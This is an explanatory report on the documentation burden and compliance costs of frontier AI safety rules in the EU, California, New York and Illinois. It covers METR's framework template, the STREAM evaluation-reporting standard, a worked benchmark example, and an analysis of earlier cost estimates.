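# The cost and usability of documentation and templates for frontier AI risk assessment

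## What developers must write and where the cost arises

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Laws usually define the term by training compute. New York's law, for example, covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Developers of these models write documents about the severe harm the models could do, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human direction.

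Some of this paperwork began as voluntary practice. Leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and legislators have since made much of the same practice law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report whose analysis runs to June 2026, compares nine schemes, including six US state bills, the EU's Code of Practice and a proposal by the AI company Anthropic. Four duties appear in all nine: the developer writes a safety framework, publishes it at least in part, assesses the risks of its models, and takes measures to reduce them. Writing and publishing the framework are paperwork, and assessing and reducing risks create more of it. Templates, checklists and free software now exist to help with the writing, but how much they can help depends on what developers have to write, when, and for whom.

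### The documents over one model's life

A developer that trains a new frontier model and offers it in Europe, California and New York has more documents to write if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Both states reserve their heavier duties for companies above that line, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model.

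Before a model goes on sale, its developer needs a safety framework, a standing document on how the company identifies, measures and limits severe risks across all its models. In Europe, the rules for this framework are in the Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, paraphrases the Code in plain language. According to the Overview, a company has four weeks to confirm its framework after notifying the European Commission that its model meets the threshold for "systemic risk", and must confirm it at least two weeks before launch. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, receives an unredacted copy within five business days. The company then reassesses the framework at least once a year.

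California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish the framework and update it annually, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) explains. A company that sells in both places therefore writes for a regulator who sees the whole document and a public that sees only the unredacted parts.

The model report, which developers also call a system card or model card, accompanies a model's release and covers that model's tests, risks and safeguards. Signatories to the EU Code must deliver it to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, and must publish a summary if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The equivalent in California and New York is a "transparency report" on the developer's website. California's version summarises capabilities, intended uses, the results of risk assessments, outside evaluations and safeguards, according to *California Assumes Role as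 Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins. New York requires a report from every frontier developer, whatever its size, by the time it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of one.

A model report is a recurring expense that grows with the pace of a company's releases, because the Code requires developers to keep the report up to date. Further training, connection to new tools or more computing power per answer can each require an update if the change is material. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before putting the changed model on the market. A serious incident or a marked advance in evaluation methods can also trigger an update. For the most capable models on the market, developers must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless nothing material has changed, a more capable model is due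 within a month, or the model qualifies as no riskier than one already assessed. Each update includes a log of what changed and why.

Companies also use their models in-house, sometimes well before the public can. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state rolling summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk. Signatories to the EU Code address some of the same topics in the model report, which includes a high-level account of development plans for the next six months and the role of other AI systems in them.

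Incident reports have the shortest deadlines. Under the Code, a developer has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A bill analysis from the California Legislature (2025) names the Office of Emergency Services as the recipient in California. If a thief copied a model's weights (its numerical parameters) and the theft met all three legal definitions, the developer would have to report it to New York by about the third day, to Brussels by the fifth and to California by the fifteenth.

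Besides these documents, Code signatories keep a larger body of records that may never be requested. These records detail their evaluations, safeguards and main risk decisions, and signatories must be able to retrieve them if the AI Office asks. They keep the core documentation for at least ten years after the model's release.

### The duties side by side

SB 53 has been in force since the start of 2026, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. The RAISE Act takes effect a year later, under the text on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) page.

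| Rule | Dates | What the developer writes | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter (voluntary) | Underlying AI Act rules apply since 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | Framework; Model Report to the AI Office by release; updates, for some models every six months; incident reports in 2 to 15 days | Model Report cites outside evaluations or justifies their absence |
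| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Public framework, updated yearly; transparency report at release; rolling summaries of internal risk assessments; incident reports in 15 days | Optional; developer discloses whether it used one |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Public framework; transparency report by release; incident reports in 72 hours | Optional; developer discloses whether it used one |
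| Illinois SB 315 | Approved in 2026; audits from 2028 | Public framework; risk assessment | Mandatory annual third-party audit |

Legislators have disagreed most about the last column. According to CSIS, a requirement to hire an outside evaluator was added to the California bill in July 2025 but dropped from the final text, and New York's legislators removed a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois kept the requirement. An audit changes the paperwork as well as adding to it, because an auditor needs records that an outsider can follow, and notes that work well for an internal team may not be clear enough.

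### A federal law that might replace the state rules

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no such law. On 2 December, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that states were still moving ahead "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the main attempts to override state AI laws over the previous year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

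The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The original version would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. On 19 November, Trahan released a new summary that replaced the clause with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was not yet out. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report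 that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

Developers would still have had to produce documents under the July version. The bill text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), requires large developers to publish a framework, submit a summary of risks from internal use every three months unless they agree another schedule, and pay for an annual audit of whether they follow their framework. All frontier developers would have to publish a machine-readable transparency report for each new model and report incidents within 72 hours. The very largest would also have to retain a licensed verification body that reports on them at least every six months. A single federal rule could spare a company from writing several versions of the same document, but it would add an audit that neither California nor New York requires. If the federal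 rule set a minimum standard instead of a maximum, the company could have to meet both the federal requirements and stricter state ones.

Industry groups emphasize the cost of inconsistent rules. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that conflicting state rules burden smaller businesses most. This argument is weaker here than in other areas of AI law, because California and New York place their heavier duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million. Schruers also worried that states will define the same terms differently. That concern applies directly, because each definition determines whether a document is required at all.

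### Administrative and substantive cost

Administrative cost is the cost of producing, checking, filing and updating documents, while substantive cost is the cost of the work they describe, such as running tests or adding safeguards. The distinction is hard to apply to real work.

**Example – A biology evaluation**

A developer wants to know whether its new model could help a person with little training to plan work on a dangerous pathogen. It sets up an evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do. Biologists write the questions and a marking scheme. Engineers choose the prompts, tools and settings that bring out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation, because a careless set-up can make a dangerous model look harmless. Human experts answer the same questions to provide a baseline. Staff then run the test, mark the answers and work out what the score means. All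 of this work counts as substantive cost and falls under Measure 3.2 of the EU Code, the duty to run evaluations.

The developer must then write up the evaluations. Measure 7.3 calls for a description of the procedure, scoring and elicitation, comparisons with human baselines and other versions of the model, and five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Administrative costs include the time spent drafting this text, having lawyers and security staff check it, and preparing a redacted version for the public.

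The cost of documentation is hard to separate from the cost of testing, partly because the same people often do both. The biologist who wrote the questions may be the only person who can judge whether a sample answer is safe to print, and a time sheet that lists only "biology evaluation" will not separate the hours. Filling in the report can also require new testing. If the team never collected a human baseline, completing one line means recruiting experts and running a new experiment. The manager who receives the bill may well blame the paperwork, although nearly all of the money went on testing.

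Some tasks are hard to classify as either risk assessment or documentation. The Code requires a developer to explain why it considers a model's risks acceptable and to name the foreseeable circumstances in which that reasoning would fail. If the developer worked this out before approving the release, it only has to write it down; otherwise, it will be doing its risk analysis while drafting the document. A rough test is whether the task would still be worth doing if nobody outside the company would read about it. The baseline and the risk analysis probably would be, but the redacted copy would not.

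Good headings and sample text can shorten the drafting, but developers still have to run the evaluations. A thorough template may raise the substantive cost by showing that some tests still need to be done. Companies that were already testing their models and publishing the results would have paid part of both costs anyway, so the cost of a legal duty is only what it adds.

### Detail and expert time

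Outsiders need detail to check a developer's claims. If a report states only that a model stayed below the danger threshold in biology, a reader cannot tell whether the model is safe or the developer tested it lightly. An account of the elicitation and a few raw samples help the reader judge, and the Code calls for random samples so that others can interpret the results independently. SB 53 also depends on detailed disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, describes an approach in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims.

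Few people can supply this detail, and because a model report is due by release, the specialists who have to write or check it will probably still be running the final tests. Polishing the description of an evaluation takes time they could spend on a further evaluation, which someone who cares only about safety could reasonably prefer. Detail also brings risks, since a full account of a biology test may reveal trade secrets or information useful to an attacker. Redaction deals with this but takes more expert time.

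The Code makes some allowance for this. Developers may refer back to earlier reports or cover several models in one, and smaller companies may give less detail. A developer acting in good faith can also have 15 extra days for the full model report if it promptly files an interim one with its reasons for proceeding and any changes in the wider risk landscape. This takes pressure off specialists in the last days before a launch, but for up to 15 days the AI Office may have a company's conclusion without the test results behind it, while the model is already on sale. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still faces as it puts its law into practice.

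How severe this trade-off is depends on the answers to three empirical questions. How many staff hours do the documents take, and how long do they delay releases? Do the people who write them use the available templates and checklists, and can readers find what they need in the finished documents? Do shared tools, meaning software, data formats or templates that several developers can use freely, make the documents less work to produce and more consistent across companies?

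## What the templates and checklists ask for

Templates and checklists show early on roughly how much work the documents involve, because someone has to find an answer for every field. They don't show how many hours the work will take, because some one-line answers are already on file and others need a new experiment.

Some fields require a known fact, such as a release date. Others require a number that staff may have to calculate or measure, such as the uncertainty around a test score. A third kind requires a judgement, such as whether a risk is acceptable, from someone with the authority to make it.

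### Basic facts about a model

The EU's *Model Documentation Form*, part of the Code of Practice's Transparency chapter, covers mostly factual information. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduced the form in March 2025 so that companies could record the required information in one place. The requirements come from Article 53 of the AI Act and two of the Act's annexes. Annex XI covers details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, licence, training data, training compute and energy consumption.

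No one in a company is likely to know all of this. Engineers know the architecture and the compute, data teams know where the training data came from, and lawyers know the licence terms. If nobody metered energy consumption, someone may need to estimate it. Most of the administrative work is therefore collecting answers from several teams and keeping them current.

To protect confidential information, the form marks each item to show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products. Developers must give downstream providers their items without waiting for a request. Regulators receive theirs only after the AI Office requests them, stating the legal basis and purpose. Developers must still document every item, even if no regulator ever asks to see it.

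### The case for releasing a model

The Model Report is much more demanding. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out what it must contain. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of that chapter. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, restates the requirements in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as 20 numbered items under five headings. Many of the items have several parts.

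The model description is largely factual, and training and product teams can copy much of it from existing documents. Staff describe the architecture, the training method and the versions on sale or in use, and explain how these differ from the company's other models. They also set out how the model should behave, including the principles it should follow, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

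The reasons for proceeding cover why the risks are acceptable, how large a safety margin the company has left, how it reached the decision, and whether outside evaluators influenced it. Senior management has to supply these reasons because they reflect its judgement, but a junior employee can write them up.

The risk documentation is the longest part and mixes all three kinds of field. Besides reporting the evaluation results, the company estimates each risk and compares its level when safeguards are in place with its level for a fully elicited model. Under METR's sample text, these estimates can be risk scores, matrices or probability distributions. For any of these, specialists would have to combine test results with assumptions about attackers and users. Security engineers must describe their protection goal, the measures they have taken and how far these match international standards.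 Evaluation managers must list the access, computing power and other resources that testers received.

For the remaining items, the company attaches or links to reports from independent evaluators and explains how it chose them. It also describes wider developments that could alter the risks, such as new architectures that make models much more capable or cheaper to run. Research staff would know about these developments, but this information may be among the company's most valuable trade secrets.

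According to METR's account of the Code, the company sends the AI Office an unredacted report unless national security law prevents it. Outside evaluators may send the details of their access directly to the office. The public summary can leave out commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken the safeguards if published.

### Sample text for a safety framework

METR's document is mainly a draft of the safety framework itself, written as though by an imaginary developer. It is well over 10,000 words long. METR has released it into the public domain, so a company can copy or change it without permission.

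Much of the text is ready to use, with square brackets where a company must add its own details. One paragraph leaves blanks for the probability that the company's models will exceed their current cyber risk level within a certain number of months. The writer must also supply a range of dates, a justification and the main uncertainties. This forecast needs people who understand both the company's research plans and cyberattacks. Another section lists the jobs a company must assign, with suggestions such as a Chief Risk Officer to monitor risk assessment. A human resources department could fill in these names.

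A developer can copy the sample text quickly, but the commitments in it may be expensive to keep. The text commits the developer to run light evaluations at points such as each doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). For models that could help a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, the developer would have to verify that testers could not find a universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests) in thousands of hours of adversarial testing. A company that keeps these commitments without budgeting for them will have a framework it cannot follow. This matters more in Illinois and under the proposed federal law, where outside auditors would check whether the company follows its framework.

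Some of the hardest parts of METR's template are still blank. It includes a measurable danger threshold for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. For harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, METR suggests safeguards but leaves the company to define the threshold. There is less agreement on how to measure this risk, and nobody has developed a measure that the template could use.

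METR's revisions show how quickly a template can go out of date. The original April 2025 version followed the third draft of the Code, and METR warned that the template had not been reviewed for legal compliance. In August, METR updated it to match the final Code. The update removed a duty to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, reduced the public transparency requirements and added detail on model reports. It also introduced coloured boxes to separate template language from optional material. A developer that had adopted the April text would have needed to review it line by line after four months.

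The November 2025 version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* added material from California's SB 53. A colour key shows whether each passage comes from the EU rules, from SB 53, or from neither. It also has a new section on internal use risk reports, which cover models that a company uses in-house.

METR's *Published company policies* page describes the example frameworks as "illustrative only". In the November version, METR adds that it does not believe the text is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. Signatories to the Code commit to a state-of-the-art framework, so a company that only fills in the blanks might not meet that standard.

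### Reporting a single evaluation

A company can use one framework for all its models, but it needs a separate write-up for each evaluation. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard, a checklist of what each write-up must disclose, which they developed after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

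STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- threat relevance (3), such as which kind of attacker the test concerns
- test construction, grading and scoring (9)
- model elicitation (3)
- model performance (3)
- baseline performance (5), meaning the human or other scores against which readers can compare the model
- results interpretation (5)

All 28 criteria apply to a test only if it uses both human and automated graders and reports on baselines in both possible ways. The grader criteria do not apply to multiple-choice tests, and which baseline criteria apply depends on whether humans took the test. For example, 19 criteria apply to a multiple-choice test without a human baseline, and 23 apply to an open-ended test with a human baseline and one type of grader.

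Each criterion has a minimum level and a "full credit" level. For uncertainty, the minimum is a suitable measure, such as a confidence interval. Full credit also requires the number of test runs, and the figures must appear in text, a table or a clearly labelled graph. A reviewer gives one point for full credit, half a point for the minimum and nothing for less. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion, although they include half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

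The three-page template turns the criteria into sentences with blanks. Developers fill in one part once for all their chemical and biological tests and the other part separately for each test. For ten multiple-choice tests with human baselines, that could mean five entries on interpretation plus 15 for each test, or 155 in all. The real number would be lower, because a company can describe its threat models, model versions and usual elicitation methods once.

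McCaslin and colleagues wanted their template to add little work beyond what a rigorous evaluation already takes. They wrote sample answers themselves, found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria, and suggest that the template might even save time. That is reasonable, but their sample answers were invented, and real ones take more work to produce. One sample answer, a paragraph long, describes a human baseline in which 15 experts are paid $200 an hour for a test of up to eight hours. That baseline would cost up to $24,000 in basic pay, before bonuses and staff time.

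#### Details too sensitive to publish

Some of the information STREAM asks for could help an attacker. Developers can therefore black out parts of a sample question, as long as readers can still see how difficult the task is. They can also leave out other sensitive details without losing marks by using third-party attestation. The developer gives the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which examines them and provides a statement for the developer to include in the public report.

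Suppose a company has tested its safeguards with new jailbreaks. An attestation from an institute that has examined the methods gives the public some assurance without teaching readers how to break the model. The institute's specialists need time to read the material before the report comes out, and the attestation's value depends on how closely they examine it and whether readers trust them.

### A worked example

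**Example – A 100-question biology benchmark**

An invented company wants to know whether its new model could replace the advice of a trained scientist. It has written 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers, about virus experiments that have gone wrong. When the staff begin the report, they have the model's answers but no human baseline. The table uses invented figures to show how they might complete the 20 criteria that apply.

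| STREAM item | Company's entry | Work needed | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and threat | Fixing failed virus experiments; novices trying to make a known virus | Copy | Biosecurity lead |
| Result that would rule the risk out | A score below 50%; fixed before testing on virologists' advice | Decide | Biosecurity lead, head of safety |
| Sample question and answer | One typical question, with the virus's name blacked out | Copy | Question writers, security staff |
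| Number of questions | 100, all used | Copy | Evaluation engineer |
| Format and scoring | Four options; one point per correct answer | Copy | Evaluation engineer |
| Answer key | Two virologists wrote it and a third checked it | Copy | Question writers |
| Model version | Near-final version without safeguards; about as capable as the released one | Analyse | Training team |
| Safeguards and attempts to bypass them | No active safeguards to bypass; the model refused no questions | Copy | Evaluation engineer |
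| Elicitation | Prompts, settings and length limits; no tools or extra training | Copy | Evaluation engineer |
| Model's score | 46% on average | Copy | Evaluation engineer |
| Uncertainty | 36% to 56%, with 95% confidence; ten runs | Analyse | Statistician |
| Other test conditions | 49% with web search | Analyse | Evaluation engineer |
| Human participants | 20 biology undergraduates from two universities | Analyse (new study) | Study manager |
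| Human score | 62% on average (56% to 68%, with 95% confidence) | Analyse (new study) | Study manager |
| Human test conditions | Three hours; internet but no AI; bonuses for high scores | Analyse (new study) | Study manager |
| Conclusion | Risk below the company's threshold; usual safeguards are enough | Decide | Head of safety |
| What would have changed it | 50% or more here, or worrying results from expert testers | Decide | Head of safety |
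| Forecast | Better prompts may add five points in six months; the next model may pass 50% | Analyse | Research lead |
| Time to consider the results | Nine working days | Copy | Project manager |
| Disagreements | One of five reviewers wanted a second test | Copy | Safety team |

Staff can copy ten of the form's 20 answers. Seven need new analysis, including three that depend on a new study, and three need a decision. Removing the ten factual questions would halve the form but probably save far less than half the work.

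The meaning of the uncertainty entry can depend on the method used to calculate it. If the 100 questions are a sample of all the similar questions the company could have written, the standard error is the square root of 0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 100, or about five percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side of the score, from 36% to 56%. The model scored below the 50% line, but it might have scored above it on a different set of questions.

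The statistician could instead measure only how much the score varied between the ten runs. If those scores had a standard deviation of two points, the 95% interval would be about 45% to 47%, entirely below the line. Repeating the test reduces the effect of chance in the model's answers, but it cannot show how the model would do on other questions. STREAM lets evaluators choose the measure, so either interval could earn full credit, and two companies could give readers very different impressions of the same result.

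Someone must also decide whether 46% rules out the risk. The company set the 50% threshold in advance, which makes it harder to move after a disappointing result, but never said whether the average score or the whole interval had to fall below it. If the whole interval had to, the model would have needed a score of about 40% or less. This is why one reviewer asked for a second test, and recording that objection makes the report more useful.

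The human baseline tests whether the 50% threshold is sound. The virologists advised 50% because they expected undergraduates to score higher than that, and the study confirmed this. If the students had averaged 40%, the model's 46% would have beaten them and would have been poor evidence that it could not help a novice. The company could skip the study if it explained why and gave another point of comparison. That would be cheaper, but readers would know less about what 46% means.

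If the test used short written answers instead of multiple choice, the company would have to meet three more criteria. If another AI model marked the answers, the staff would have to name that model, describe its instructions and state whether anyone had checked its marks. For full credit, they would have to report how closely its marks agreed with another marker's or explain why nobody had compared them.

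### Keeping the effort proportionate

The Code has a lighter route for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. As METR restates the rules, the older model must either have been on the market before 10 July 2025 or have gone through a full assessment under the Code with acceptable results. The developer must also know enough about how the older model works and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score at most negligibly higher on relevant light tests, and have no other known change that would materially increase risk.

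If the new model qualifies, its developer can run lighter evaluations, use fewer outside testers, simplify the report and choose not to publish a summary. The developer must still explain why the model qualifies. If the older model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another model for comparison or do a full assessment. This route suits a smaller, cheaper version of a model already on sale. Reports on new flagships take the most work, but flagships will rarely qualify because companies build them to score higher.

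In-house models raise a similar problem, because a company may use several versions of one model at once, and a separate report on each would repeat most of the text. The company could report only on the riskiest version and state that the others are no more dangerous. This works if the versions differ mainly in overall ability, but less well if one is better at biology and another has wider access to the company's computers, since staff would first have to assess both to know which is riskier.

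Technical annexes can keep the main report short for managers while preserving the detail for specialists, but they save more reading time than writing time. The rules also differ on what a developer may place in other documents. The Code accepts links to outside evaluators' reports and to the description of how a model should behave. STREAM gives no credit for information that appears only in another document, even a good human baseline in the benchmark's original paper. STREAM's rule gives readers all the evidence in one place, but the developer has to copy it and keep the copies correct.

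A company can also reuse one text for several regulators. The colour key in METR's November framework helps by letting a lawyer find the passages that a change in SB 53 would affect without rereading the rest. But deadlines can differ, and a company that followed the August text's EU deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach could report too late in New York.

Smaller developers can use METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a basic template for companies whose models are not yet among the most capable. It starts with preliminary, low-cost evaluations. STREAM lets these companies compare their results with those of a more capable frontier model instead of paying for a human baseline. If the frontier model is acceptably safe, a lower score is reassuring. But McCaslin and colleagues warn that repeated comparisons with ever stronger models can hide a dangerous level of ability.

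McCaslin and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators fill in the parts of the report they know best, such as how they built the test. The developer's staff then don't have to reconstruct the evaluators' work, but the developer still has to check that the finished report is consistent.

### Detailed fields or short ones

The main argument for detailed fields is that vague ones can be filled in without informing anyone. If a company is asked how it developed a test, it could answer "with input from leading experts". If it is asked what experience the question writers had and whether anyone independently checked the answer key, it would have to give facts or leave a visible gap. Specific questions also help different reviewers reach the same result. McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two recent model reports with a near-final version of STREAM, then clarified the wording based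 on the scorers' feedback.

Small details can change the meaning of a score. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI changed a published laboratory benchmark from multiple choice to open-ended questions for its o3 model, to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but a reader who knew only the benchmark's name could have compared the score with results from the multiple-choice version. One sentence about the format prevents this mistake and takes almost no effort to write.

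Detailed fields can also save time, in theory. Several teams often write parts of a report under pressure before a launch, and with a clear list they don't have to argue about what to include. A company writing its first report would benefit most. A company with an established format would first have to move its material into the new one.

One argument for short, flexible fields is that the subject changes quickly. A field that is useful this year may be irrelevant next year, but staff will still fill it in because the form requires it. METR's August framework set one danger threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but noted that the developers of three models had already taken precautions because their models might have reached an equivalent level. The Code requires at least one risk level beyond a company's current models, so those developers would have had to write another themselves.

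Fixed fields also work poorly for some evaluations. In a human uplift study, researchers compare people who do a task with AI help to people who do it without. Practitioners told McCaslin and colleagues that these studies involve many choices with no obvious best answer, such as whether to examine one laboratory step closely or a whole project in less depth. STREAM offers preliminary advice for these studies instead of a scored checklist. A long form at this stage could push researchers towards studies that are easy to report.

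A complete form can also mislead. STREAM scores only the quality of the reporting, so a company could earn full marks for an honest account of a badly designed test. That is still better than a vague account, because an expert reader could find the flaw. But a busy official might take a high score as evidence that the model is safe, which McCaslin and colleagues expressly warn against.

The Code's drafters faced the same tension and acknowledge in a note on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page that their chapter required "difficult trade-offs". Much of the disagreement may be about the wrong fields. Factual fields are cheap to complete and let readers check the rest, so there is little reason to remove them. Most of the expense comes from the human baseline, the forecast and similar work, so a regulator that wants to reduce the burden has to decide which of these it can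 do without. Judgement fields need room for an explanation, because a yes or no to "Is the risk acceptable?" would be almost impossible to check.

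## Estimates of cost made in advance

Analysts began to estimate the cost of AI rules in 2021, years before any developer had to write a Model Report. Some listed the tasks involved and estimated the cost of each. US officials estimated a total number of hours, and one policy researcher asked language models for estimates. All of these figures are forecasts made before the rules took effect. Some include the cost of testing a model and others only the cost of reporting on it, so readers need to break down the totals before comparing them.

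### Where "17%" and "€400,000" come from

Writers on the EU AI Act often quote two cost figures, 17% of what a company spends on an AI system and €400,000 for a single system. Both come from research for the European Commission. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated how much time companies would spend on five requirements: training data, documents and record-keeping, provision of information, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. The total therefore includes both administrative and substantive costs. The Commission's proposal applied these requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses students or decides who gets into a school. The EU's rules for general-purpose models came later.

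In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, an arm of the US think tank ITIF, used the study's numbers to make a much more alarming forecast. According to Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and a small or mid-sized company would pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) lists the duties that create these costs, from building a quality management system to updating the documents after a substantial change. The forecast leaves out effects the centre considered unquantifiable, such as lost investment in start-ups.

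CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the original study, objected to this use of its work. According to its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the 17% applies only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total, and applies in full only to a company that doesn't already meet any of the requirements. If high-risk systems account for 10% of AI spending, the estimate falls from 17% to 1.7% of all AI spending, or from €31 billion to about €3 billion. The real figure would be lower still, since most companies already check that their systems are accurate.

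The €400,000 is mostly the price of a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. CEPS had estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The centre probably added the top of the range to one year's maintenance, which gives €401,400. A company pays the set-up cost only once and can use the same system for its next product.

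The Commission and Mueller also disagreed about whether to count this cost. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff had left it out because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures, and the staff thought including it would be "misleading". A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the centre's cost estimates were "largely overstated". Each side may have been right about a different kind of company, since a start-up with no written procedures would face the full cost, while an established maker of medical devices would face little of it.

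Other writers have often repeated these numbers without the conditions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the €400,000 to "some AI systems and models", which is wider than the original scope. One of the two references it gives for the figure is the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which cannot contain an estimate for a law proposed four years later. For the 17%, it cites the article in which CEPS explained the limits of that figure. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) repeats both numbers as evidence that compliance by hand will be expensive, without saying that the 17% assumes a company starting from nothing.

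Neither number is for a frontier model. By one later estimate, building GPT-4 cost roughly €457 million. Seventeen per cent of that would be €78 million, enough to employ almost 400 people for a year at €200,000 each.

### A strict EU draft, priced in 2023

In December 2023, as EU negotiators approached their last round of talks, The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, published a cost estimate for general-purpose models. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* estimates the cost of complying with Article 28b, a draft from the European Parliament and the strictest version then under discussion. It puts that cost at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment needed to build a model, with the lowest percentage for the largest model.

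The table shows how the parts add up. The totals and the GPT-4 figure for internal evaluations follow from the memo's assumptions.

| Cost | Model at 10^24 operations | GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | Model at 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €507,500 | €644,000 |
| External evaluations | €101,200 | €160,900 | €410,200 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
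| Total compliance | €823,700 | €1,028,400 | €1,414,200 |
| Investment in the model | €60.7 million | €456.5 million | €1,992.5 million |
| Compliance share | 1.34% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

For the internal evaluations, The Future Society assumed five extra staff for three months. Three operations and legal officers, each on €200,000 a year, would cost €150,000 for the three months, and two research scientists, each on €424,906, would cost about €212,500. It also assumed that the work would take a third longer for every tenfold increase in training compute, so evaluating the largest model would take a little over five months.

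The memo estimates that an external evaluation costs about €92,000. This covers ten days of expert time at $3,000 a day, a flat €30,000 for the evaluator's other costs, and a month's work by 1.5 of the developer's staff. The memo assumes that one model in ten will fail and need a second evaluation, which raises the average cost to €101,162. For a model at 10^26 operations, it assumes that an evaluation takes three months and that the chance of failure is 90%.

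These sums are correct, but the 1.34% is the compliance cost as a share of the investment and the compliance cost together. As a share of the investment alone, it would be 1.36%.

Documentation accounts for only €20,000 to €30,000 of the flat €360,000, or between 1% and 4% of the total cost of compliance, depending on the size of the model. The Future Society based this figure on the Commission's 2021 estimate for a high-risk system, not on what a report on GPT-4 would contain. It argued that general-purpose models are more complicated but that Article 28b required less detail, so the two differences would roughly cancel out. The other €330,000 is for quality management and matches the top of the CEPS range. Quality management therefore makes up most of the alarming €400,000 and a large part of the reassuring 0.07%, and much of the contrast between the two figures comes from dividing by a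 bigger number.

### How well that forecast has aged

The memo found no private model above 10^26 operations in December 2023. New York's law now starts at that size, so the last column of the table is the most relevant. The investment figure in that column assumes that hardware costs rise in proportion to compute, at 2023 prices for the A100, an Nvidia chip. Newer chips can do more computation for the same money. If they cut the investment to a quarter, or about €500 million, compliance would still cost less than 0.3% of that amount.

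A larger problem is that the memo charges the full price of the hardware to one model, although a developer can use the same chips again. If the developer used them for ten models like GPT-4 and charged a tenth of the hardware price to each, the investment per model would fall from €457 million to about €85 million, and the compliance share would rise from 0.22% to 1.2%. On the other hand, the memo charges every model for a new quality management system, which a company needs to set up only once.

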